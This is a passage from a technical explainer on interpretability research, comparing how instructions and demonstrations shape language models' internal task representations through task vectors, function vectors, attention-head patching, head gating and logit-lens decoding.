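# Do instructions and demonstrations give a language model the same internal task representation?

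## Two ways to set a task, and how its trace is found in the network

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People set it a task by writing a prompt, a text whose likely continuation is the answer. They mostly do this either by showing solved cases, called demonstrations, as in "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:", or by describing the task in an instruction, as in "Map a country to its capital: Egypt". A capable model continues either prompt with "Cairo". In both prompts, Egypt is the query, the case left for the model to solve. A prompt with ten demonstrations is called 10-shot, and one with only the query is called zero-shot.

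Neither prompt changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Whatever makes the model produce capitals rather than currencies or languages must therefore arise while it processes the prompt. The ability to pick up a task from the prompt is usually called in-context learning.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model represents a task in the same form when given instructions as when given demonstrations, even though the two prompts share only the final query. By "task representation" they mean the information inside the network that produces the right mapping from inputs to outputs, as opposed to the answer itself. If the task is to name a country's capital, for example, the task representation is the information that leads the model to answer "Cairo"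 for "Egypt" and "Lima" for "Peru". If both prompts produce the same representation, someone who wants to monitor or steer a model from the inside can look for the task in one place. If they don't, that person may need a separate detector for each of the many styles of prompt.

### The parts of the network that matter here

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that features in much of the early work). The prompt then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J, and every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. This running vector is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write one layer's update as

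$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. GPT-J has 16 in each layer, so 448 in all. The update is a plain sum, which is convenient for researchers: they can isolate what one head contributed, or swap it for something else, and leave the other terms as they were.

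The last position matters most because the model predicts the next token from the state there. In "Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:" the last token is the final colon. The demonstrations can influence the answer only through information that attention heads move to that colon at some layer.

### Task vectors: overwriting one state

In October 2023 two groups independently published methods for extracting the task representation that demonstrations produce. The simpler method comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They conjectured that the early layers compress the demonstrations $S$ into a single vector $\theta$, and that the later layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$ without going back to the demonstrations:

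$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\ \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ is the early part that turns demonstrations into $\theta$, and $f$ is the later part that uses $\theta$.

An ordinary run can't test this, because the early layers have access to the query as well as the demonstrations, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. So Hendel and colleagues separated the two halves. They wrote their prompts with arrows ("Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →"), ran the model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →", and copied the state at the last arrow after some layer $L$. This copy is the task vector. Then they started a fresh run on a bare query, such as "Egypt →", replaced the state at the arrow after layer $L$ with the task vector, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They chose $L$ for each model by trying different layers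 on a development set.

Patching means replacing an activation in one run with an activation from another, and a large share of the experiments in this field are variations on it. The run that receives the activation contains no demonstrations, so any gain over the bare query must come from the patched vector.

The gain was large. Over 18 simple tasks and seven models, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting with demonstrations, while bare queries reached only 10 to 20%. On country capitals, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 17% from the bare query, 84% with the task vector and 86% with the demonstrations themselves. (The averages hide some poor cases. On English-to-Spanish translation the small Pythia 2.8B model went from 10% to only 26%, against 76% with demonstrations.)

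Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector still dominates when it conflicts with the demonstrations, by giving a model demonstrations of one task and patching in the task vector of another. When the demonstrations changed present-tense verbs to the past tense and the vector came from prompts that changed them to the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. So the vector mostly determines the later layers' output, though the lower second figure means the demonstrations may still have some influence.

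All of these tasks have one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the vector forms or how the later layers use it. Two years later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

### Function vectors: summing the heads that carry the task

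A state copied from the last arrow contains everything the network has put there, including leftover information from the dummy query and the prompt's format. To isolate the part that carries the task, Todd and colleagues examined the attention heads one by one, because heads move information to the last position.

First they averaged. For a task $t$ they took a set $P_t$ of 100 10-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, recorded the output of every head at the final token, and took the mean for each head:

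$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Each prompt ends in a different query, such as Egypt or Peru, so details specific to one query tend to average out, while what all the prompts have in common remains in the mean.

Next they made prompts that look right but carry no usable information about the task, by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations: "Japan: Santiago; Chile: Paris; France: Tokyo; Egypt:". Call such a prompt $\tilde{p}$. They ran the model on it twice, once untouched and once with a single head's output replaced by its mean from the good prompts, and compared the probability of the correct answer $y$. The difference is the causal indirect effect of that head:

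$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] \;-\; f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ as the next token.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.12 on the shuffled prompt above. Patching in one head's mean output raises this to 0.30, so the head's effect on that prompt is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. On a second shuffled prompt, which ends in "Peru:", patching in the same head's mean output raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.20 to 0.24, an effect of 0.04. The head's average effect on the capitals task is then 0.11. If its average on antonyms is 0.05, its score over the two tasks is 0.08. A head that leaves both capitals' probabilities unchanged when patched in scores zero on that task, however active it is.

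Todd and colleagues computed this average for every head, with 25 shuffled prompts for each task and 18 tasks in the case of GPT-J, and kept the heads with the highest scores as a set $\mathcal{A}$ (a different $\mathcal{A}$ from the one in Hendel's equation). GPT-J's set has ten heads, because for most tasks the gains flattened out at about that number. The function vector of a task is the sum of their mean outputs:

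$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set of ten heads is the same for every task, so the function vector for antonyms differs from the one for capitals only because those heads have different mean outputs on the two tasks.

To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, $\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way up the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). Hendel and colleagues overwrote the existing state. Adding preserves it, so the vector has to affect the output alongside what the state already contained.

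Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on zero-shot prompts and from 39.1% to 90.8% on shuffled ones. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, zero-shot accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten real demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The shuffled baseline is high partly because a model can guess some tasks from wrong labels.

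Todd and colleagues had first tried something closer to a task vector. They added the average of the whole state at one layer, which raised GPT-J's accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5% on the same zero-shot prompts. This isn't a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because they overwrote the state rather than adding to it, chose the best layer for each model, and used different tasks.

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that the function vector does more than push up the likely answers. If the vector worked by shifting a word's representation by a fixed amount $v$ to reach its opposite, then "big" $+\,v$ would give "small" and "small" $+\,v$ would give "big", which is possible only if $v = 0$. Since one nonzero vector produces antonyms in both directions, something in the network must compute the opposite after the vector is added. This fits the finding that the vector works in early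 and middle layers but does almost nothing in late ones, as one would expect if it triggers a later computation and does not contain the result. The vector also works in prose that looks nothing like a list of demonstrations. After the words *The word "x", means*, the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of producing an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The score tests one head at a time, so a head that helps only together with another head can score near zero. It also ranks heads by how well they repair one kind of broken prompt, and a different kind might pick out different heads. Still, the heads it finds matter for ordinary prompting too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models and found that accuracy with demonstrations depends mainly on the function-vector heads, and much less on induction heads, which copy what followed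 an earlier occurrence of the current token. Both 2023 methods start from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues later adapted function vectors to instructions, which made it possible to compare the two.

### Reading a vector as words

Patching and adding show what a vector does. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, is an attempt to see what it says in words. At the end of a normal run the model rescales the final state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector from the middle of the network:

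$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step. One then lists the tokens with the highest scores. The same method works on a whole state, a function vector or the output of a single head.

Sometimes the list clearly reflects the task. When Hendel and colleagues applied the lens to the country-capital task vector of LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens included "capital", "cities" and "administrative", although no prompt contained those words. The function vector for the same task in GPT-J gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", which are possible answers rather than a name for the task. The antonym vector gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy".

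Sometimes the list is uninformative even though the vector encodes the task. The country-capital task vector of Pythia 12B yields "the", "in", "a" and a string of single letters, yet the model still gets 58% of capitals right when the vector is patched in. The lens reads a vector from the middle of the network as if it already used the coordinates of the output layer, which is known to be a bad assumption in early layers.

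### Four things "the same representation" can mean

With these tools, the claim that demonstrations and instructions give "the same" task representation splits into four claims:

- The same heads: the heads with the largest causal effect under demonstrations are also the ones with the largest effect under instructions.
- The same direction: the two vectors point the same way in activation space. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.
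- The same effect when swapped: a vector from one kind of prompt does the job of a vector from the other kind.
- The same readable content: the logit lens turns both into the same words, or into words for the same thing.

A model can answer "Cairo" to both prompts without satisfying any of these, because many different final states rank "Cairo" first. In some cases it may not even need a task representation. When the prompt contained only the country name, LLaMA 13B still got 17% of capitals right, and the 7B model 28%. On those queries, both prompts could succeed whatever traces they leave.

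Different attention heads can produce the same task representation. The residual stream is a sum of the vectors written to it, so if one head writes a vector under demonstrations and another writes the same vector under instructions, the later layers receive the same input and give the same answer. Shared heads are weak evidence of a shared representation on their own, because one head can write different vectors on different occasions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output reads as "cities" when the task is to name capitals and as "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

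The direction of a trace is no safer a guide to its effect, because the layers above the point of insertion respond to a vector nonlinearly and can treat very different inputs alike. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an extreme case in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. Two prompts could therefore leave traces with a cosine similarity near zero and still lead to identical answers.

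Swapping tests behaviour directly, but a swap can fail even when both prompts produce the same answers. Equal answers show only that each trace works in the prompt that produced it, while a swap tests whether it works in a different prompt. Suppose that under an instruction, part of the task information stays at the positions of the words "its capital", and heads in the upper layers fetch it from there. The model follows the instruction correctly, but a researcher who copies the state at the last token halfway up the network gets an incomplete trace, and the transplant fails.

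A vector can work even when the words it decodes to make no sense. The English-to-French function vector in GPT-J decodes to nonsense but still produces correct translations 44.7% of the time on zero-shot prompts. Nadaf, in a single-author preprint, reports the same for vectors with accuracies above 90%. He subtracts the average state after bare prompts from the average state after demonstrations, whereas Todd and colleagues sum the outputs of attention heads. This may be why his decoded lists are incoherent throughout, while theirs were often meaningful. Todd and colleagues also built artificial vectors that match a function vector's top 100 decoded words almost exactly but work much less well. The original vectors scored 48.2% on antonyms and 83.2% on capitals, while the artificial ones scored 4.8% and 58.1%.

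## Which attention heads carry the task: tests by causal effect

To test whether instructions and demonstrations work through the same attention heads, Davidson and colleagues ranked every head by its causal indirect effect, once for each kind of prompt. In each model, only a few heads rank near the top of both lists. How much this shows depends a good deal on how the lists were made.

### Twelve models, fifty tasks

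Davidson and colleagues' study, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers 12 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Eight are the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-2 7B. A base model has only learned to predict text, and post-training then trains it to follow instructions. The other four models are versions of OLMo-2 7B from successive stages of its training. Most of the detailed analysis is about the 3B and 8B Llama models.

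The 50 tasks come from Todd and colleagues' collection and are simple, with short answers. They include giving antonyms, capitals, currencies and plurals, translating a word, and picking the adjective out of a list of five words. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks, such as judging sentiment, because demonstrations show which labels the model should use but a short instruction often doesn't specify them.

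Llama-3.1-405B, which is about fifty times larger than the largest model under study, wrote the instructions. It received solved examples of an unnamed task and had to work out the task, then write ten prompts that might help a smaller model perform it. Twenty rounds produced about 200 short instructions per task, nearly all of 16 tokens or fewer, and another twenty produced longer ones. For naming a country's capital, the short instructions include "Map country names to their capitals" and the vaguer "Identify the administrative center". One of the long ones describes a capital as the city where a president or monarch typically lives and conducts official business.

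For each model and task, Davidson and colleagues kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy. They then computed each head's mean output over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly, 20 for each instruction. Averaging over five wordings removes some of what is specific to each wording, just as averaging over queries removes details such as Egypt or Peru. Using only correct answers rules out one explanation for a difference between the lists of heads, that the model failed to understand one kind of prompt.

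### An instruction that says nothing about the task

Shuffling the answers is enough to make demonstrations uninformative, and it leaves the prompt's words, layout and length as they were. Shuffling does not work for an instruction. "Capital its to country a map" is ungrammatical, but it still gives the task away. Deleting the instruction changes the length and layout of the prompt, so any effect could come from those changes. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with other text of about the same length and about the same probability under the model. They did this in three ways. For the instruction "Country to capital city correlation", the replacements include:

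- Equiprobable tokens, such as "ields Plug AD Allman". A program samples these one at a time, so that each is about as probable after its predecessors as the corresponding token of the real instruction was after its own.
- Real text, such as "A major German defensive position", a fragment from Wikipedia.
- An instruction for another task, such as "English to German dictionary lookup".

They then scored each head the way Todd and colleagues had, by patching its mean output on the real instructions into prompts made of a replacement and a query.

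The three replacements test slightly different things. Gibberish and Wikipedia fragments set no task, so a head can score well on them just by conveying that there is some task to perform. A request for German translations sets the wrong task, so a head that restores the right answer has to contribute something specific to capitals. Davidson and colleagues point this out, and the heads they found with other tasks' instructions differ somewhat from those they found with the other two replacements. But overall, the top heads changed little with the type of replacement or the length of the instruction. Davidson and colleagues therefore averaged each head's effect over all six combinations and took the 20 heads with the highest averages.

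### Equal accuracy, and how much of it a vector restores

The comparison is only interesting if both prompts actually work. This is how the four main models did on average over the 50 tasks, with no intervention:

| Model | Ten demonstrations | Instruction (mean of the five best) | Query only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 79% | 83% | 11% |
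| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 77% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 85% | 8% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the cleanest comparison, since it scores about 85% with either instructions or demonstrations and 8% with neither. The two prompts' scores differ more in other models. The base version of Llama-2 scores 74% with demonstrations and 58% with instructions, while the base version of OLMo-2 scores 73% with demonstrations and 82% with instructions.

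Davidson and colleagues then built an instruction function vector from the 20 instruction heads and added it about a third of the way up the network. On prompts that contained only the query, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They had not expected this to work so well. People can word an instruction in many ways, and it seemed likely to them that the resulting task information would spread over too many heads for a sum of 20 to capture it. (The base version of Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, but there the fixed layer appears to be a poor choice: its instruction vector works best after layer 15, and the rule puts it after layer 11.)

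Demonstration function vectors reach higher accuracies than instruction vectors, but the comparison is uneven because Davidson and colleagues added each vector to a different kind of prompt. They added the demonstration vector to shuffled 10-shot prompts, which already show what an answer looks like and were also used to score the demonstration heads. They added the instruction vector to bare queries, which differ from the filler-plus-query prompts used to select the instruction heads. The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that demonstrations produce a better representation of the task.

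### Seven shared heads, or four

The top 20 heads for instructions mostly differ from the top 20 for demonstrations. The two lists share 7 heads in each of the two 3B models and 4 in each of the two 8B models.

Whether 7 or 4 is a lot depends on how many heads two unrelated lists would share. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32, or 1,024. If someone drew two lists of 20 at random, each head on one list would have a chance of 20 in 672 (or 20 in 1,024) of also being on the other, and the expected overlap would be

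$$\frac{20 \times 20}{672} \approx 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20 \times 20}{1{,}024} \approx 0.4$$

heads. The observed overlaps are more than ten times as large, so it is hard to maintain that the two prompts use wholly separate machinery.

But this calculation treats a head in the first layer as no less likely to make the list than one in the middle, and heads with large causal effects cluster. In the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B they come mostly from layers 12 to 15, as Adler, Byers and Crovella found in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). A fairer chance level fixes how many heads each list has in each layer and randomizes only which heads they are. With $d_\ell$ demonstration heads and $i_\ell$ instruction heads in layer $\ell$, and $H$ heads per layer, two unrelated lists would then share

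$$\sum_\ell \frac{d_\ell\, i_\ell}{H}$$

heads on average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both lists were spread evenly over the same four layers. The expected overlap would be $400/96 \approx 4.2$ heads in a 3B model and $400/128 \approx 3.1$ in an 8B model, not far below the actual 7 and 4.

In the base models, the two sets of heads can't be clustered that strongly in the same layers, because the instruction-only heads are several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads. In the post-trained models, the average depths are almost identical, which makes accidental overlap more likely. Some of the overlap therefore probably occurs only because both sets are concentrated in certain layers, and more so after post-training.

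Taking the top 20 heads is also a stricter selection in a larger model, because 20 heads are 3% of the heads in a 3B model but 2% in an 8B model. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes the number of function-vector heads as an empirical choice that grows with the model's total number of heads. We therefore can't conclude from 7 and 4 that larger models keep the two kinds of prompt further apart.

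### A few strong heads or many weak ones

In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effects also fall more steeply from the top of the demonstration list than from the top of the instruction list. Davidson and colleagues divided the average causal effect of the leading demonstration heads by that of the leading instruction heads. In the 3B model this ratio is 5.4 for the top 10 heads, 3.9 for the top 20 and 2.6 for the top 100. In the 8B model it is 2.7, 2.2 and 1.8.

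The ratios are much smaller when calculated from medians, which a few very strong heads can't pull up. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median effect of the top 100 heads is about the same for both prompts, and in all four OLMo-2 models it is higher for instructions. Across the whole network, the median head also has a larger effect under instructions, by a factor of about two to six in the four main models, but these effects change the probability of the answer by only about one part in a hundred thousand or less.

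Davidson and colleagues conclude that demonstrations work through a small number of strong heads, while the information from instructions is more spread out. But a head's causal effect depends on the prompt that receives the patch. A shuffled 10-shot prompt already contains ten answers of the right type, so a single head may need to contribute less to make the model answer "Cairo" than it would after a Wikipedia fragment. That could inflate all the demonstration scores. It wouldn't easily explain why the ratio shrinks as the list of heads gets longer, since uniform inflation would raise the scores of strong and weak heads by the same factor. The claim about the shape of the distribution is therefore better supported than any particular ratio.

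If it is right, it also makes the head count less reliable. When effects decline gradually down the ranking, the heads in 15th and 30th place have nearly the same score, so chance differences in sampling decide which of them makes the top 20. The instruction list would then be noisier than the demonstration list, and this noise would account for part of the disagreement between them. But the instruction heads stayed much the same across different replacements and lengths, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

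### Crossing the heads with the activations

Building a function vector involves two separate choices: which heads to add up, and which prompts to record them on. Davidson and colleagues crossed the two. The idea comes from neuroimaging, where researchers use one task to locate a brain region and then record from that region during another. Let $\mathcal{A}^D$ and $\mathcal{A}^I$ be the top demonstration and instruction heads, and $\bar{a}^D$ and $\bar{a}^I$ a head's mean output under each kind of prompt. The crossed vectors for a task are

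$$v_{I \leftarrow D} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^I} \bar{a}^{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{D \leftarrow I} = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^D} \bar{a}^{I}$$

so $v_{I \leftarrow D}$ uses the instruction heads but records them while the model reads demonstrations, and $v_{D \leftarrow I}$ uses the demonstration heads while it reads an instruction. If the two kinds of prompt shared one mechanism, it should make little difference which list of heads one used.

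Both crossed vectors produced lower accuracy than the uncrossed ones in every case. The vector that combined instruction heads with demonstration activations mostly did better than the one that combined demonstration heads with instruction activations, though not in base models evaluated on shuffled 10-shot prompts. The gap widened when Davidson and colleagues inserted each vector at its best layer.

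The effect of a crossed vector depends on which 20 heads it is built from. In control tests, vectors built from the heads with causal scores closest to zero left accuracy where it had been without any vector, and vectors built from the heads with the most negative scores often lowered it. These controls don't show how much of a crossed vector's effect comes from the heads that are on both lists, though. In a 3B model, a crossed vector always contains the 7 shared heads, which may account for most of its effect.

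Davidson and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a second measurement. They averaged the causal effects of each list's heads on the other kind of prompt. In all four models, instruction heads helped more on demonstrations than demonstration heads helped on instructions. The researchers take this as a sign that the model handles instructions with heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, but handles demonstrations with heads that are less useful for instructions. They think it also suggests that learning from demonstrations may be the more basic ability.

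The published averages do have that order in absolute terms, but they are not directly comparable because the best demonstration heads have much larger effects on their own prompts than the best instruction heads have on theirs. Dividing each figure by the effect of the native heads (the heads selected on that kind of prompt) makes them comparable. The percentages in this table are recalculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper. The other figures are average gains in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

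| Model | Demonstration prompts: native heads | Demonstration prompts: instruction heads | Share | Instruction prompts: native heads | Instruction prompts: demonstration heads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.388 | 0.290 | 21% | 0.356 | 0.177 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.555 | 0.414 | 16% | 0.716 | 0.268 | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.364 | 0.310 | 23% | 0.285 | 0.095 | 33% |
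| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.465 | 0.366 | 25% | 0.675 | 0.188 | 28% |

The order reverses in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction heads have 21% of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstrations, while the demonstration heads have 50% of the instruction heads' effect on instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two shares are nearly equal.

Davidson and colleagues address the worry about scale by pointing out that the median head has a larger effect under instructions, so causal effects are not uniformly higher for demonstrations. But the median head has almost no effect under either prompt. The heads that matter here are the ones on the two lists, and their effects are two to five times larger under demonstrations than under instructions.

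The absolute figures are the right measure if the goal is to get the largest possible effect from a given set of heads. The share seems a better measure of how much of one mechanism the other mechanism's heads cover, and by that measure the demonstration heads cover more of the instruction mechanism than the instruction heads cover of the demonstration mechanism.

The accuracy results still stand, because they don't depend on this comparison of scores. Vectors made from instruction heads and demonstration activations usually do better than the reverse combination. The reason is less clear, because the two vectors differ in their activations as well as their heads, and demonstrations already yield the stronger function vector when the heads and activations come from the same kind of prompt. The result supports the view that instruction heads carry usable task information while the model reads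 demonstrations, but it doesn't establish which of the two mechanisms is more basic.

### Switching off many heads at once

All of these scores come from patching one head at a time into a broken prompt. An alternative is to leave the prompt intact and weaken many heads together until the model can no longer do the task. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, did this with a separate gate for every head, a number $G_{\ell h}$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. A gate of 1 leaves the head as it is and a gate of 0 silences it. The model's weights stay frozen while an optimizer adjusts the gates to minimize

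$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

The first term is the model's usual prediction error on prompts $x$ with answers $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid, clipped so that this term can't dominate. It increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates toward open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them toward closed.

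Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with the sign that pushes them open and once with the sign that pushes them shut. If a head helps with the task, its gate stays open in both fits, and if it interferes, its gate stays shut in both. If a head makes no difference, its gate is open in the first fit and shut in the second.

Refitting the gating scores from different random starting points, on tests of syntax, common sense and mathematics, did not consistently pick out the same heads. On syntax, fewer than 2% of heads in each of the four Llama 3 models tested counted as helpful in all ten runs. Across the three kinds of test, 84% of heads counted as either helpful or harmful in at least one run. Apparently many different subsets of heads are enough for the same task, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active. So a single list of "the heads for this task" depends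 partly on the search that produced it. The results still agree fairly well with single-head patching. On six of Todd and colleagues' tasks, the heads that stood out under patching also had much higher gating scores than the rest.

For the comparison between instructions and demonstrations, Nam and colleagues fit one set of gates to two opposing goals. They wanted the model to go on answering one kind of prompt and to fail on the other. Apart from the nudging term, the quantity to minimize is

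$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathrm{error}_{\text{retain}}(G) - \mathrm{error}_{\text{forget}}(G)$$

Nam and colleagues fit the gates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, with each task taking a turn as the test task. The six tasks were antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The demonstration prompts had ten examples, and the instruction prompts had a description of the task and one example.

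The gates also worked on plurals, a task not used to fit them. Gates meant to preserve demonstrations and disable instructions reduced accuracy only from 98% to 92% with demonstrations, but from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates meant to do the opposite were less selective. They reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% with demonstrations, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. Across the six tasks, accuracy with the type of prompt the gates were meant to preserve held up on four tasks for demonstrations and three for instructions. It held up for both types only on translation and past tenses, and for neither on antonyms.

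Nam and colleagues conclude that instruction following and in-context learning may be separable at the level of heads, to an extent that varies by task. Gates fit on translation and antonyms carry over to plurals. This is good evidence that the heads are tied to how a task is given, by instruction or by demonstration, rather than to any one task, since otherwise the gates should have no particular effect on plurals.

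The two kinds of prompt can still share heads even though the gates separate them. The optimizer only needs to find some heads that one kind requires and the other doesn't, and it can leave every shared head open. The result is therefore compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding of 7 shared heads out of 20 in the same model. The instruction prompts also contained an example, so the experiment separates ten examples from a description plus one example. Some of the heads that the gates shut off might process a long series of examples as such, rather than infer the task from them.

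### How far the list depends on the method

The gating results suggest that a list of heads isn't a fixed property of the model. Two studies from 2026 show how much the list can change with the rule used to select heads, even when all the prompts are demonstrations.

Adler and colleagues ranked heads without patching. They used a large body of ordinary text to estimate each head's usual output at a colon, then ran the model on demonstrations that end in a colon and measured how far each head's average output departed from that estimate. The heads with the largest departures were their candidates for carrying the task, and finding them took only one run of the model per prompt. They compared their top ten with the top ten by causal indirect effect on six tasks.

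In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists shared 2 or 3 heads out of 10 on every task. The causal heads came from layers 12 to 15, and the others mostly from layers 6 to 9. Which list worked better depended on the task. On capitals, the model answered 91% of bare queries correctly with a vector summed from the causal heads and 1% with a vector from the other list. On English-to-French translation, the figures were 0% and 38%.

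In GPT-J, the two lists of 10 heads shared 7 on antonyms, 5 on capitals and 4 on past tenses, and the vectors worked equally well. Two lists can therefore both carry a task even when most of their heads differ. On past tenses, the two lists gave accuracies of 100% and 97%, whereas ten randomly chosen heads gave at most 1%.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, instead ranked heads by how consistently they represent a relation across formats. They prepared prompts for seven relations, such as antonym and cause–effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and ranked the head highly if prompts about the same relation gave similar outputs whatever the format. The top 20 heads by this measure included 1 of the top 20 by causal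 effect in Llama-3.1-8B, none in Llama-3.1-70B, and 1 and 4 in two Qwen2.5 models.

Yet the two sets of heads occupy similar layers. This helps with the earlier problem of chance, because it shows that lists can come from similar depths and still share almost nothing. The small overlap also means that a ranking by causal effect can miss heads that represent the task independently of format, which are the most relevant heads in a search for a common task representation.

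Head lists are sensitive to the selection rule, but Davidson and colleagues used the same rule for both kinds of prompt, and the lists are more stable when the rule is constant. The overlap of 4 or 7 out of 20 heads therefore probably reflects more than this instability. Adler and colleagues recomputed the causal ranking for GPT-J on three single tasks and recovered 7, 8 and 7 of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had found by averaging over many tasks. Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts and still found the same causal heads, so even a considerable change in how the demonstrations look need not change the list.

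The 20 to 35% agreement between instructions and demonstrations is low compared with the 70 to 80% between repeated measurements. The comparison isn't exact, since GPT-J is a different model and instruction scores are more diffuse, so they would probably replicate less well. Still, switching from demonstrations to instructions seems to change which heads have the largest causal effects more than repeating the measurement would. The rule for choosing heads matters at least as much. Yang and colleagues select heads by the words their outputs decode to, and report a 73% overlap between the two kinds of prompt.

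## What the heads write: tests by decoding into words

Patching a head shows how much its output affects the answer, but not what the output contains. To examine the contents, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to turn each head's output into a list of words, then picked out the heads whose words describe the task. They found that these were mostly the same heads under instructions and under demonstrations.

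They wanted to explain why a model's accuracy depends so much on how someone phrases a request. On antonyms, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B can vary by a factor of four between prompts that ask about the same words. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It uses 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a product's maker or a musician's instrument, forming plurals and translating words. Nearly every task has six instruction wordings. For capitals, they range from "The capital city of Japan is" to "What capital city does this country have?" followed by the country. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Davidson and colleagues found only 4 shared heads among the top 20.

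### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues call a head a lexical task head for a given prompt if at least one of the ten highest-scoring tokens in its decoded output is on a list of words that describe the task. For capitals, the list consists of "city", "cities", "capital", "capitals" and their spelling variants. For antonyms it has "reverse", "opposing", "opposite" and a Chinese character with the same meaning. To qualify for a whole style of prompt, a head must pass this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style:

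$$\frac{1}{|P_{t,s}|}\sum_{p \in P_{t,s}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{Top}_{10}(a_{\ell j}(p)) \cap W_t \neq \emptyset\,\big] \;\geq\; 0.10$$

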